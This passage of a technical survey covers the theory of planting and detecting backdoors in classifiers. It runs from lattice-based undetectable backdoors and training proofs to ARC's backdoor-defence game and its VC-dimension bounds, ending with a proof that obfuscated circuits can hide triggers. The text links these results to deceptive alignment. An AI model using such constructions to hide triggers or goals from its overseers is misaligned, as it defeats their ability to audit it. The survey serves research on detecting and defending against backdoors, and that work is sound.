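Later work strengthened the evidence for the assumption. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gives a direct reduction from LWE to CLWE. With known results on LWE, this means that a CLWE solver would also yield an efficient algorithm, running on ordinary computers, for worst-case lattice problems. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) restates a version of this reduction for secret directions with only k nonzero entries, where γ need only grow like √(k log n). Keys that change few input numbers are of this type. As *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) notes, other researchers have since used the layers to build public-key encryption and to prove that certain learning tasks are hard, so a fast way to find the layers would have consequences well beyond backdoors.

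Ordinary statistics miss this regular structure because the layers are so close together that the mean and variance of the g's along the secret direction are almost exactly those of a normal distribution. A test that looks for a direction with unusual variance, as Spectral Signatures does, finds nothing. Bruna and colleagues also prove, without any assumption about lattices, that any algorithm that works only with approximate averages over the data needs more than polynomially many of them, even if the averages are very precise.

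A tester with unlimited time could find the key by trying every direction, because for the right direction all the inner products ⟨g, s⟩ lie near a whole number plus ½. The guarantee therefore holds only against efficient tests. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the 2026 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues, gives a different construction without this restriction.

### Proof of correct training

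A cautious bank might ask Snoogle for a cryptographic proof that it ran exactly the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. Methods for verifying outsourced computation can provide such a proof, but Snoogle could supply a valid one and still deliver a backdoored classifier by tampering only with the random numbers that the algorithm takes as input. Showing the bank those numbers doesn't help either, because they are the weights of the first layer, which the bank already has.

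Cryptographers encountered this problem in 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that a random number generator standardised by NIST, the US standards agency, could contain a backdoor. The Snowden revelations later added to the concern.

The proof has to cover the randomness too. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to arrange this:

- The bank supplies the random numbers.
- Snoogle proves that it sampled them correctly.
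- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol. In the simplest such protocol, each server commits to a secret random bit, all of them reveal their bits, and the result is the parity of the bits. One honest server is enough to make the parity random, because the others have to commit before they see its bit.

For random Fourier features, the first option takes little work, because the bank can draw the g's and b's itself and check that the delivered network contains them. For networks that use randomness throughout training, the bank needs a proof of the entire computation, which takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself. None of these options helps a bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise, because the bank has no agreed algorithm to check against.

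### A version with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, to show that the approach isn't specific to cosines. Each feature is max(0, ⟨g, x⟩) with a random vector g, and the classifier outputs +1 if the average of the features exceeds a threshold.

Here the provider draws the g's from a normal distribution with slightly more variance in one secret direction, which has only a few nonzero entries. Activate adds a multiple of this direction to the input. This makes the inner products ⟨g, x⟩ spread out more, and since the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, the average of the features rises. The backdoor can only change the output from −1 to +1, not the reverse.

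Finding a sparse direction of extra variance is the sparse PCA problem. Its hardness rests on the planted clique conjecture, which is about random graphs where each pair of nodes is connected with probability ½. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell such a graph from one where someone has also connected all pairs among k chosen nodes, if k is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. The conjecture is about typical random graphs, whereas the cosine backdoor relies on lattice problems being hard in the worst case.

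The key adds less here than it may appear to. For inputs of length 1, the average of the features is normally about 0.40. With a secret direction of twice the normal variance and a key of length 2, it rises to about 1.20. Multiplying the whole input by three has the same effect on an honest network, because the average is proportional to the input's length. The key's advantage is that it changes only a few numbers in the input. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise this version.

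### What a single trigger gives away

Activate adds the same vector to every input, so a customer who buys one cleaned application from Snoogle can subtract the original from it to obtain the key, then use the key to clean any other application. The signature backdoor was designed to prevent this.

The leaked key also lets the bank detect Snoogle's backdoor by computing ⟨g, s⟩ for each feature. In an honest network, the chance that one of these values lies within 0.01 of a whole number plus ½ is about 2%. The chance that ten features all do so is about one in 10^17, so finding this pattern in every feature is practically conclusive evidence of the backdoor. The backdoor stays undetectable only as long as nobody outside Snoogle sees both an input and its trigger.

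| | Signature | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | any classifier | one hidden layer of cosine units | one hidden layer of ReLU units |
| Undetectable to efficient testers who have | queries only | all the weights | all the weights |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | worst-case lattice problems are hard | planted clique conjecture |
| What a customer learns from one trigger | nothing that helps make others | the key | the key |

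The 2022 constructions are easy to confuse. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, published a blog post about its 2024 paper on backdoors. The post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, describes the 2022 backdoor as based on a digital signature scheme, but then explains the random Fourier features construction, which uses no signatures. The random-feature version is the relevant one because the post discusses a defender who can read the weights.

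Both white-box constructions are also limited to one hidden layer, and their proofs hold only if the first layer keeps its initial weights. Most networks start from random weights, but training then adjusts all of them. With a key of length 20, moving a feature's weight vector g by 0.025 along the key's direction shifts the phase by half a cycle and cancels that feature's sign change. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept.

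### Backdoor strength

The 2022 definition doesn't require the key to be useful. If anyone can quickly find adversarial examples in honestly trained classifiers, a provider could deliver such a classifier and use a standard search for adversarial examples as its Activate algorithm. The search needs only the classifier, which the provider can store in the key. This "backdoor" satisfies the definition perfectly because the delivered classifier was honestly trained, but it gives the provider no power that its customers lack.

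Bogdanov and colleagues therefore propose to measure what the key adds. They study the opposite kind of adversarial example, a pair of clearly different inputs for which the model gives almost the same output. For a model M with key z, the backdoor strength is

(the smallest gap between M(x) and M(x') that an efficient attacker without the key can produce) / (the largest gap between M(x) and M(x + z) over all inputs x).

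If the best attacker without the key can bring two outputs no closer than 0.1, while someone with the key can always bring them within 0.001, the strength is 100. At a strength of 1 or less, the key gives no advantage.

A natural way to measure the strength of a backdoor that flips labels is to divide the length of the shortest change an attacker without the key can use to flip a label by the length of the key. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the strength of the CLWE backdoor is below one, so people without the key can efficiently flip labels with smaller changes than the person who planted it. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and give no proof.

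The similarity formula for random features suggests why it should be true. A random step of length 1 reduces the similarity between the old and new features by a factor of several hundred million, leaving them almost unrelated. The sign of the new features' weighted sum is then close to a coin toss, so an attacker who tries a few such steps should soon flip the label. These steps are shorter than the key, which has length at least 2, and 20 or 63 in the examples above. This argument is rough, but it leaves a wide margin for error.

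The criticism undercuts the 2022 paper's claim that its triggers require much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples, about d^ε for a small ε compared with about √d. The √d figure comes from the general argument described earlier, and inputs to a particular classifier may be much closer to its boundary. Goldwasser and colleagues also cited evidence from 2021 that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial examples, which would have made a planted weakness more valuable.

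The proof of undetectability is unaffected. The key is still convenient, since its holder can flip the classification of any input by adding the same vector, without searching or querying the model. But this is much less control over the classifier than the loan example suggests. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness when the honest classifier is robust.

### What this means for certifying robustness

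Some methods certify a classifier's answer on a given input by proving that no change smaller than some radius can flip it. Goldwasser and colleagues regard undetectable backdoors as a significant obstacle to such certificates, and the definition of white-box undetectability makes that obstacle precise.

Suppose a training procedure plants a white-box undetectable backdoor that can change the classifier's output on any input by moving that input a distance of at most r. An efficient certifier that reads the weights and never issues a false certificate can't issue a certificate of radius r for a backdoored classifier, because every input has a differently classified input within that distance. If the certifier issued such certificates for honestly trained classifiers with more than negligible probability, it could be used to detect the backdoor. So it almost never certifies honest classifiers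 at radius r either, even if they are perfectly robust.

This argument is weak for random Fourier features. Its radius r is the length of the key, and if attackers can already find flips at shorter distances, certificates of that radius would be false even for an honestly trained classifier. The argument doesn't rule out certificates for much smaller radii. The signature backdoor defeats only certifiers that rely on querying the classifier. Extending the argument to certifiers that read the weights would require a white-box undetectable backdoor in a training procedure that reliably produces robust classifiers.

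The hardness of CLWE also limits honest training. In 2019 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues described classification tasks for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to determine it, but no efficient algorithm of a certain restricted type can find it. Bruna and colleagues extended this to all efficient algorithms, assuming that the lattice problems are hard. On those tasks, every efficient learner produces a classifier with adversarial examples, even without tampering. The result covers only specially constructed tasks, while a dishonest provider can plant a backdoor in a classifier for any task.

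## 2024: backdoor defence as a game, with unlimited computing power

### From auditing the model to checking each input

A bank that cannot tell whether Snoogle's classifier has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular application triggers one. Static detection means judging the model as a whole, and the 2022 constructions defeat every efficient form of it for the models they cover. Dynamic detection means judging, while the model runs, whether its current input is a trigger.

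The signature backdoor shows how much easier dynamic detection can be. A bank that has found the backdoor's verifier can run it on every incoming application and refuse any that contains a valid signature.

Christiano and colleagues say they study dynamic detection because of the 2022 results. They also argue that dynamic detection is enough when the attacker can change the model only once, because a defender who checks each input has a chance to correct the model afterwards. If there are only two possible labels, a bank that recognises a trigger knows that the honest answer is the label the classifier didn't give, so the detector and the classifier together work as a repaired classifier.

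Unlike the 2022 definitions, their theory also has no backdoor key and no limit on how far a trigger may be from an ordinary input. The attacker plants only one trigger but may change the model in any way, whereas most earlier theory assumed that the attacker tampers with training data.

### The moves of the game

The game uses a class F of functions that map n-bit inputs to 0 or 1, such as all the classifiers that one network architecture can compute. ARC suggests that for models with longer outputs, one can think of reading the output one bit at a time. The players also agree on a tolerance ε. The moves are:

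1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D and shows it to the attacker.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It is valid if f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) and if f* differs from f on a random input from D with probability at most ε.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input from D. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*.
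5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can draw any number of random inputs from D, labelled by that function. It wins by accepting on heads or rejecting on tails. On tails, it also wins if f* is not valid.

F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A defender can win half the time by tossing a coin, so only a confidence above ½ is better than guessing. The attacker has unlimited computing power, and in this first version of the game the defender does too. The next section covers the harder problem of defending in polynomial time.

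In the loan example, f is the honest classifier, D is the distribution of applications, and x* is a randomly chosen applicant. Snoogle must deliver a classifier that changes this applicant's decision and almost nobody else's. The game also lets Snoogle choose f and D, which is a worst-case assumption.

### Why the trigger is random, and why it comes second

If the attacker could choose the trigger, no defence would work in general. The attacker would find two functions that agree on almost all inputs and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender could not tell which one had the backdoor.

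Drawing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry, but only if the attacker has to choose f first. Christiano and colleagues show why with a small class. D is uniform over all n-bit inputs, and F contains one function for each input a, which outputs 1 on a and 0 everywhere else. The VC dimension of F is 1, since no function in F outputs 1 on two different inputs.

Suppose the attacker could choose f after seeing x*. It could let f output 1 only on x*, and let f* output 1 only on a random input b. The two functions differ only on x* and b, which for n = 20 is about two inputs in a million. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender sees a random function from the class and a random input unrelated to it, so the defender wins only half the time. (If b equals x*, the attacker changes f instead.) In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one.

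In the actual game, the attacker must choose f first, for example the function that outputs 1 on a. The trigger x* then almost certainly differs from a, so f(x*) = 0, and the only function in the class that outputs 1 on x* is the one built for x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input it receives. With this rule and D uniform, the defender loses with probability 2^(−n), or about one in a million for n = 20.

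*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies watermarks and attacks on models, instead lets the attacker choose the inputs, and shows that under its definition a defence exists for every task with bounded VC dimension. It notes that in Christiano and colleagues' game the random trigger makes defence easier, but the attacker's greater control in other respects makes it harder. ARC regards the random trigger as a simple proxy for an asymmetry that is hard to formalise for an AI with a hidden goal, where nobody draws the trigger at random.

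### The threshold at 1/d

Let d be the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence any defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity between two constant multiples of dε. So as n grows, the confidence approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d. The full proof gives explicit constants:

- Some attacker keeps every defender's confidence down to max(½, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2).
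- Some defender achieves at least max(½, 1 − 15dε) against every attacker.

The constants differ by a factor of about 30. For intervals on a line, which have VC dimension 2, a tolerance of one in a million guarantees that the defender wins with probability at least 99.997%.

### An attack on a shattered set

The attacker uses a shattered set of d points, meaning that functions in F can label the points in every possible way. It chooses one point, s, as a safe point, gives each of the other d − 1 points probability ε (or 1/(d − 1), if that is smaller), and gives s the remaining probability. For each labelling of the set, the attacker fixes one function in F that produces it, then picks f at random from the fixed functions that label s as 0.

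If the trigger x* is not s, the attacker chooses the function f* whose labelling differs from f's only at x*. This f* is valid because x* has probability at most ε.

The defender now receives a random labelling and a point. Flipping one label in a random labelling gives another random labelling, so f* has the same distribution as f, whatever x* is. The defender can safely accept if the point is s, but can only guess on any other point. Those other points have total probability (d − 1)ε, capped at 1, so the defender loses with at least half that probability.

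More computing power does not help, because the two cases produce identical distributions.

### Relearn the function and take a vote

The defender predicts f(x'), the original function's answer on the input x' it has received. It accepts if the prediction matches the answer of the function it holds, and rejects otherwise.

The defender does not have f when the coin lands tails, but f* agrees with f almost everywhere. So the defender draws random examples labelled by the function it holds, trains a new function on them and evaluates the new function at x'. Suppose F is the class of intervals, f labels every point 0, and f* labels only a tiny interval around x* as 1. A sample of moderate size will probably miss the tiny interval. The smallest-interval learner from the first section then receives no points labelled 1 and predicts 0 for x*. The defender rejects because this prediction differs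 from f*(x*) = 1.

A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate, but one that is too large will contain inputs on which f* and f differ, possibly including x*. The learner will then reproduce the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues take m − 1 examples, where m is the first whole number above 1/(5ε). The chance that such a sample contains an input on which f* and f differ is at most (m − 1)ε, which is at most one fifth. They repeat the procedure r times with fresh samples and take a majority vote.

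They make the individual predictions with an algorithm that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 examples, it predicts the label of a new random point with error probability at most d/m.

If the defender holds f, each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average, the chance that more than half of the votes are wrong is at most 2d/m.

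If the defender holds f*, a vote can be wrong either because its sample contains an input on which f and f* differ, or because the learner would have mispredicted the trigger even with labels from f. For half of the votes to be wrong, at least one of these causes must account for at least a quarter of the votes.

- Each sample is spoiled with probability at most one fifth, independently of the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a quarter or more are spoiled is at most e^(−r/200), which more votes make as small as the defender likes.
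- By Markov's inequality again, the chance that a quarter or more of the predictions are unlucky is at most 4d/m. More votes do not reduce this, because every vote is about the same trigger.

The bound d/m applies because the trigger x* is random. The attacker chose f before the referee drew x*, so predicting f(x*) from clean examples is an ordinary learning problem with a random test point. If the attacker could choose x*, they could pick a point that the learner usually gets wrong, and then all the votes would tend to fail together.

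Averaging over the coin toss gives a losing probability of about (2d/m + 4d/m)/2 = 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

### The numbers for a VC dimension of 1,000

With d = 1,000 and a tolerance of one in a million, each learner gets about 200,000 examples and mispredicts a random input at most 0.5% of the time. With 2,000 votes, the chance that too many samples are spoiled is at most e^(−10), or about 0.005%. The defender therefore rejects an honest function at most 1% of the time and misses a trigger at most about 2% of the time, so it loses at most about 1.5% of games.

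The 2,000 samples contain 400 million examples in total. On average, f* and f disagree on at most 400 of them, which can spoil at most 400 of the 2,000 votes. If the defender instead trained a single learner on all 400 million examples, the learner's training data would include the disagreements, and it could learn the backdoor too.

| | ε = one in a million | ε = one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
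| Examples per vote | about 200,000 | about 200 |
| Bound on each learner's error, d/m | 0.5% | none (above 100%) |
| Defender's guaranteed limit on losses | 1.5% | none better than guessing |
| Losses an attacker can force | 0.05% | 49.95% |

For d = 1,000 and a tolerance of one in a thousand, 15dε equals 15, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than random guessing. Two hundred examples reveal little about a function from a class that can label 1,000 points in any way. A tighter bound would barely help, because the attack on the shattered set limits every defender to a win probability of 50.05%. At this d, the theorem guarantees something better than guessing only when ε is below about one in 30,000.

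Even in the good case, the defence would work less well for a bank than the 1.5% figure implies. The referee's coin makes a trigger as likely as an honest input, but a bank might receive one trigger in a million applications. If the defence were wrong on 1% of honest inputs, it could raise up to 10,000 false alarms for that one trigger. The bank would also need 400 million applications to run the defence as described. It wouldn't need to know the right decisions for them, because the delivered classifier supplies the labels.

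ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. A network with a million weights would therefore need a tolerance below roughly one in 30 million for the theorem to guarantee anything. This requirement may be too strict, because networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires. ARC points out that the defence uses learning, so it benefits whenever learning works better than the theory predicts.

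### Voting against poisoned data

The voting strategy comes from work on data poisoning, where an adversary tampers with a learner's training examples. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an adversary who knows the learner's test point and may replace a fraction η of the examples to make the learner fail on it. One of its motivating examples is a loan applicant who alters the bank's training data to get his loan approved.

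Hanneke and colleagues' learner splits its n examples into about 7ηn groups, trains separately on each group and takes a majority vote. The adversary can replace only ηn examples, so it can affect only about one group in seven. If it replaces ten of a million examples, the learner trains on 70 groups of about 14,000 each, and at least 60 groups stay clean. Using the 1994 algorithm on each group, they bound the error by 42ηd, which is 0.42% in this example if d = 10. They also prove that no learner can do better than a constant multiple of ηd in general. The proof uses a shattered set whose points are so rare that the adversary can relabel every copy of the point it targets.

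Hanneke and colleagues credit the idea of splitting and voting to earlier work. Christiano and colleagues say they modelled their proof closely on Hanneke and colleagues' proof. Christiano and colleagues could not use that proof's result directly because the attacker in their game changes the function itself. Every new sample can therefore contain disagreements, so their proof has to limit the probability of a spoiled sample instead of counting replaced examples.

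Giving the attacker this freedom matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. A procedure that installs a backdoor this way has to learn, from labelled examples, the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many examples of the same kind can rerun the procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor either.

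Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the rule required solving a problem related to Learning With Errors, both stayed at chance. The result doesn't limit the attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game, who can choose f* directly. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which the relearning defence doesn't need. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide such triggers.

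### The step that takes exponential time

The slow part of the defence is the 1994 prediction algorithm. It builds a graph from m points, which are the m − 1 examples and the new point. Each vertex is a labelling of the m points that some function in F produces, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one point. The algorithm then gives every edge a direction, chosen to minimise the largest number of edges leaving any one vertex.

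To predict, the algorithm looks for labellings that match the examples. If only one matches, that labelling gives the answer. If two match, they differ only at the new point, so an edge joins them, and the algorithm chooses the labelling that the edge points to.

For intervals, each edge can point to the labelling with fewer 1s. Removing a 1 from a run of 1s leaves an interval only if that 1 is at an end of the run, so each vertex has at most two outgoing edges. This gives the same prediction as the smallest interval covering the known 1s.

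For a class of VC dimension d, the edges can always be directed so that at most d lead out of any vertex. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches how the error bound follows. Suppose the algorithm hides the label of each of the m points in turn and predicts it from the others. It makes a mistake only when the edge for that point leads out of the true labelling, which happens for at most d points. The m points are all random draws from D, so the new point is equally likely to be any of them, and the error probability is at most d/m.

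*Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) finds the directions by solving a network-flow problem, which standard algorithms can do in time polynomial in the size of the graph. This is manageable for a small graph, but with d = 1,000 and 200,000 points, the graph can have around 10^2,700 vertices. The intervals avoid this problem only because a simple rule gives the answer without building the graph.

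### Drawing a nearby function at random

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that doesn't train a new function from examples. They credit Dmitry Vaintrob with an earlier version of it. The defender holds a function f' and draws a random function h from F, with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · Δ(h, f')).

Here Δ(h, f') is the probability that h and f' disagree on a random input from D, and P is a starting distribution over F that the defender fixes in advance. Physicists call the distribution of h a Boltzmann distribution. A larger m concentrates the draws more closely around f'. With m equal to one million, the probability of a function that disagrees with f' on one input in 100,000 falls by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, relative to that of f'. The defender accepts if h(x') = f'(x') and rejects otherwise.

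The defence works because the attacker has limited influence on the draw. Replacing f by a valid f* changes each disagreement Δ by at most ε, so it changes the exponential by a factor of at most e^(mε). The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 changes by at most the same factor. So no function becomes more than e^(2mε) times as likely as it would have been with f. If a draw around f would mispredict f(x*) with probability 0.1%, a draw around any valid f* does so with probability at most 0.1% × e^(2mε), which is about 0.74% when m = 1/ε.

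A larger m makes draws around f more accurate but gives the attacker more influence. With m = 1/ε and a suitable P, Christiano and colleagues show that the defender loses with probability at most a constant times

dε · log(1/(dε)).

One suitable P comes from drawing m random inputs, choosing uniformly among the labellings that F allows on them, and taking any function that fits the chosen labelling. The guarantee holds for every original function f, including those that are unlikely under P.

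This method's bound includes a logarithmic factor that relearning avoids. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the factor is about 7, ignoring constants. It appears because this method never fully excludes a function that disagrees with f' on a few inputs, whereas a learner can rule that function out with a single contrary example. Christiano and colleagues prove that the draws are this inaccurate for some classes, so a better analysis of the same argument would not remove the factor. Even with it, the threshold lies near 1/d.

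The defender can also check how accurately the draws match the function it holds. Suppose ε is one in a million, m is 100,000, and the draws disagree with f' on 0.1% of inputs on average. The same comparison between f and f' then limits the defender's probability of losing to about 0.15%, without using the VC dimension.

Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising than relearning for real backdoors, because it needs only one draw and could start from the existing weights. They suggest approximating the distribution by adding normally distributed noise to the weights of f', but their proof covers only exact draws.

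## 2024: the same game when the defender must be fast

The defender who relearns the function and takes a vote can win the game almost every time if the backdoor is rare enough. But the prediction algorithm this defender uses may need exponential time, which is too slow for a bank that has to answer a loan application. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study the game with a defender who must run in polynomial time.

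### Efficient defendability

The rules stay the same, with an original function f, a random trigger x* and a backdoored function f*. A class F is efficiently defendable if there are a polynomial p and a detection strategy such that, for every δ > 0 and every tolerance ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ),

- the defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ, and
- the strategy runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

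The tolerance ε limits the attacker, so a small ε helps the defender. Without the condition on ε, only trivial classes would qualify, because even a defender with unlimited time loses once ε reaches about 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The definition lets the defender's side choose p and so require, for example, that the backdoor affect fewer than one input in n^10.

The defender's time limit depends on 1/δ but not on 1/ε, so the defender gets no extra time when the attacker changes the function on only one of the 2^n inputs. In general, the defender therefore cannot find the inputs on which f and f* disagree by searching, and has to judge the one input it has received. The attacker still has unlimited computing power.

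### Learning is enough

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof keeps the voting defence and replaces the slow prediction algorithm with the efficient learner.

Suppose the defender runs the learner with error parameter δ/12 and failure probability δ/12. Each vote then mispredicts a random input with probability at most δ/6. By the same calculation as before, with δ/6 in place of d/m, the defender loses at most a δ/2 fraction of games to mispredictions. It loses at most another δ/2 to spoiled samples if it takes slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes.

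For intervals on a line and δ = 1%, the smallest-interval learner needs about 18,700 examples per vote, and the defender needs 922 votes. The total is about 17 million examples, which a computer can process in seconds. The tolerance must be below about one in 93,000 so that a sample of 18,700 is spoiled at most one time in five. The polynomial p in the definition keeps backdoors rare enough that a sample large enough for learning will usually miss them.

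Kaneko's 2026 theorem on poisoned training labels has a similar condition. It requires the rule that recognises triggers to come from an efficiently learnable class, whereas Christiano and colleagues require this of the models.

The defender also has an advantage over an ordinary learner because it holds a complete description of the function. It can evaluate the function on any input instead of relying on random examples. Learning theorists call such evaluations membership queries, and some classes, such as decision trees, appear to be much easier to learn with them.

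### A class that is easy to defend and hard to learn

The converse fails, at least in an idealised model of computation. In the random oracle model, every program can consult the same giant table of coin tosses, which assigns a random bit to every possible string. Christiano and colleagues take one function for each n-bit key K:

f_K(x) = the table's bit for the string K followed by x.

The class contains 2^n functions, and each of them looks like an independent series of coin tosses.

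Such functions are hard to learn. Examples of f_K give a learner no information about its values on other inputs unless the learner finds K, and trying keys one at a time takes around 2^n attempts. With n = 100, a learner that runs for 1.5^100 steps (about 4 × 10^17) has less than one chance in a trillion of finding the right key.

They are easy to defend because the attacker almost certainly has no valid f* to choose. Two random functions on n-bit inputs disagree on about half of them. With n = 20 and uniform D, the class contains about 5.5 × 10^11 pairs of functions, and the chance that a given pair disagrees on less than a quarter of all inputs is below 10^(−56,000). So almost certainly no two functions in the class are close enough for one to serve as f* for the other, and the defender can win every time by always accepting.

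The attacker also chooses D, and may do so after looking at the table. It could put nearly all the weight on inputs where two particular functions agree, which makes them close. The published proof passes over this possibility, since it bounds the chance of a close pair for a D that does not depend on the table. A counting argument closes the gap:

1. One neighbour of f supplies valid backdoors for triggers with total probability at most ε. An attacker who wants to succeed on a fraction δ of triggers therefore needs at least δ/ε neighbours.
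2. If ε is well below δ/n², some 10n of these neighbours must all agree with f on the same 10n inputs.
3. For any given choice of functions and inputs, the chance of this is 2^(−100n²), and there are at most 2^(20n² + n) choices.

Christiano and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", since the defender wins only because backdoors don't exist in the class. So they extend the class by letting each function store one special input and a fixed output for it. An attacker can now always plant a backdoor by storing x* with the wrong output. Under uniform D, the defender checks whether the input it has received is the stored one and rejects if so. This takes one comparison, and an input drawn at random from D matches the stored one with probability 2^(−n). The extended class remains hard to learn, so it has a fast defence that works even when backdoors exist, but no fast learner.

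The other objection is that nobody can run these functions, because the table is infinite, or exponentially large if cut down to the needed size. Cryptographers usually replace a random table with a pseudorandom function, which has a short secret key and which efficient algorithms can't distinguish from a random function by querying it. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that this works here too. In Conjecture 5.4, they propose that if one-way functions exist, some class of efficiently computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.

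The difficulty is that two keys of a pseudorandom function can give almost identical functions. Suppose we add a random input a to the key of any pseudorandom function and flip the function's output on a. The result is still pseudorandom, because an efficient test has only a negligible chance of querying a. But two keys that differ only in a give functions that disagree on just two inputs, so an attacker could use one as a backdoored version of the other. A proof would need either a pseudorandom function whose keys all give very different functions, or a way to defend functions that lack this property. Christiano and colleagues thought this "might not be too challenging". Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation by late 2026.

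### Puncturable pseudorandom functions

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, gives the standard argument that pseudorandom functions also make general circuits hard to learn. An efficient learner for a class that contains a pseudorandom function could be used to distinguish that function from a truly random one, which no efficient algorithm can do. The test would run the learner on an unknown function and measure the accuracy of its hypothesis on a few fresh examples. The hypothesis would be accurate if the function were pseudorandom, but no hypothesis could be accurate if it were truly random. Polynomial-size circuits can compute pseudorandom functions if one-way functions exist, so under that assumption no efficient algorithm can learn such circuits, even under the uniform distribution and with membership queries.

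This does not settle whether they are defendable, since the random-table functions above are just as unlearnable. To defeat the defender, the attacker has to change a function at one input and hide the change from someone reading the circuit. Christiano and colleagues do this with a puncturable pseudorandom function. Its owner can turn the key K into a punctured key for a chosen input x*. The punctured key gives the correct output on every other input, but the output on x* looks random to an efficient reader who has only the punctured key.

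The usual construction goes back to a 1986 paper by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. It uses a generator G that stretches a random seed s into two strings, G₀(s) and G₁(s), each as long as s. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, 2026) describes the construction as a walk down a tree. The key is the seed at the root. The function is evaluated on x by going through the bits of x in order and replacing the current seed s with G₀(s) for a 0 and G₁(s) for a 1. The final seed is the output, or its first bit if one bit is enough.

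Suppose inputs have three bits and we want to puncture the key at 101. The path to 101 goes through the nodes 1, 10 and 101. The punctured key consists of the seeds that branch off this path:

- the seed at node 0, which gives the outputs for 000, 001, 010 and 011
- the seed at node 11, which gives 110 and 111
- the seed at node 100, which is itself the output for 100

These three seeds give seven of the eight outputs. Computing the eighth requires a seed on the path. Because the root seed is secret, applying G₀ and G₁ to it gives what look like two independent random strings, so knowing the seed at node 0 does not help predict the seed at node 1. The seed at node 1 therefore looks like a fresh secret, and by the same reasoning the seed at node 11 does not help predict the seed at node 10, nor does the output for 100 help predict the output for 101. With 128-bit inputs, the punctured key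 has 128 seeds and gives every output but one out of 2^128.

### Why polynomial-size circuits are not defendable

Theorem 5.5 of the paper, which ARC's blog post numbers 5.2, concerns the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, this class is not efficiently defendable. The attack works as follows:

1. D is uniform over all n-bit inputs.
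2. The attacker draws a random key K and writes a circuit C_K that computes a puncturable pseudorandom function with one output bit. The original function f is an obfuscated version of C_K.
3. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker punctures the key at x*. It writes a circuit that outputs the opposite of C_K(x*) on x* and uses the punctured key on every other input. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated version of this circuit.

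The two functions disagree only on x*, so f* is valid even for ε = 2^(−n), the smallest tolerance that allows any backdoor under uniform D. The attack runs in polynomial time, although the game allows the attacker more time.

Without obfuscation, the defender could open the circuit and see the comparison with x*. Obfuscation alone isn't enough for the proof, because iO protects only pairs of programs that agree on every input, and f and f* disagree on one. The proof therefore uses an intermediate function f~, an obfuscated version of the circuit in step 3 that stores the correct bit C_K(x*) for the input x*. This function has the layout of the backdoored circuit but computes exactly what f computes. Padding makes all the circuits the same size before obfuscation. The proof then moves step by step from what the defender sees in the honest case, (f, x), to what it sees in the backdoored case,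 (f*, x*), and no efficient test can detect any of the changes.

Replacing (f, x) with (f, x*) doesn't change the distribution, because the attacker chose f before x* was drawn, and x and x* are both uniformly random. This is the only step of the proof that needs the trigger to be random.

The step from (f, x*) to (f~, x*) adds a punctured key and a special case for x* to the circuit. The circuit still gives the same output on every input, so the guarantee of iO applies directly. The guarantee also holds against a test that is given x*, which matters because the defender has the trigger.

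Only the stored bit changes between (f~, x*) and (f*, x*), from C_K(x*) to its opposite. If a defender could notice this change, someone with x*, the punctured key and a bit b could use the defender to help tell whether b is C_K(x*) or a coin toss. They would build the circuit with b stored for x*, obfuscate it and give it to the defender. A coin toss is the correct bit half the time and the opposite bit half the time, so a defender with advantage α would give them an advantage of α/2 in recognising C_K(x*). Puncturing rules this out unless α is negligible.

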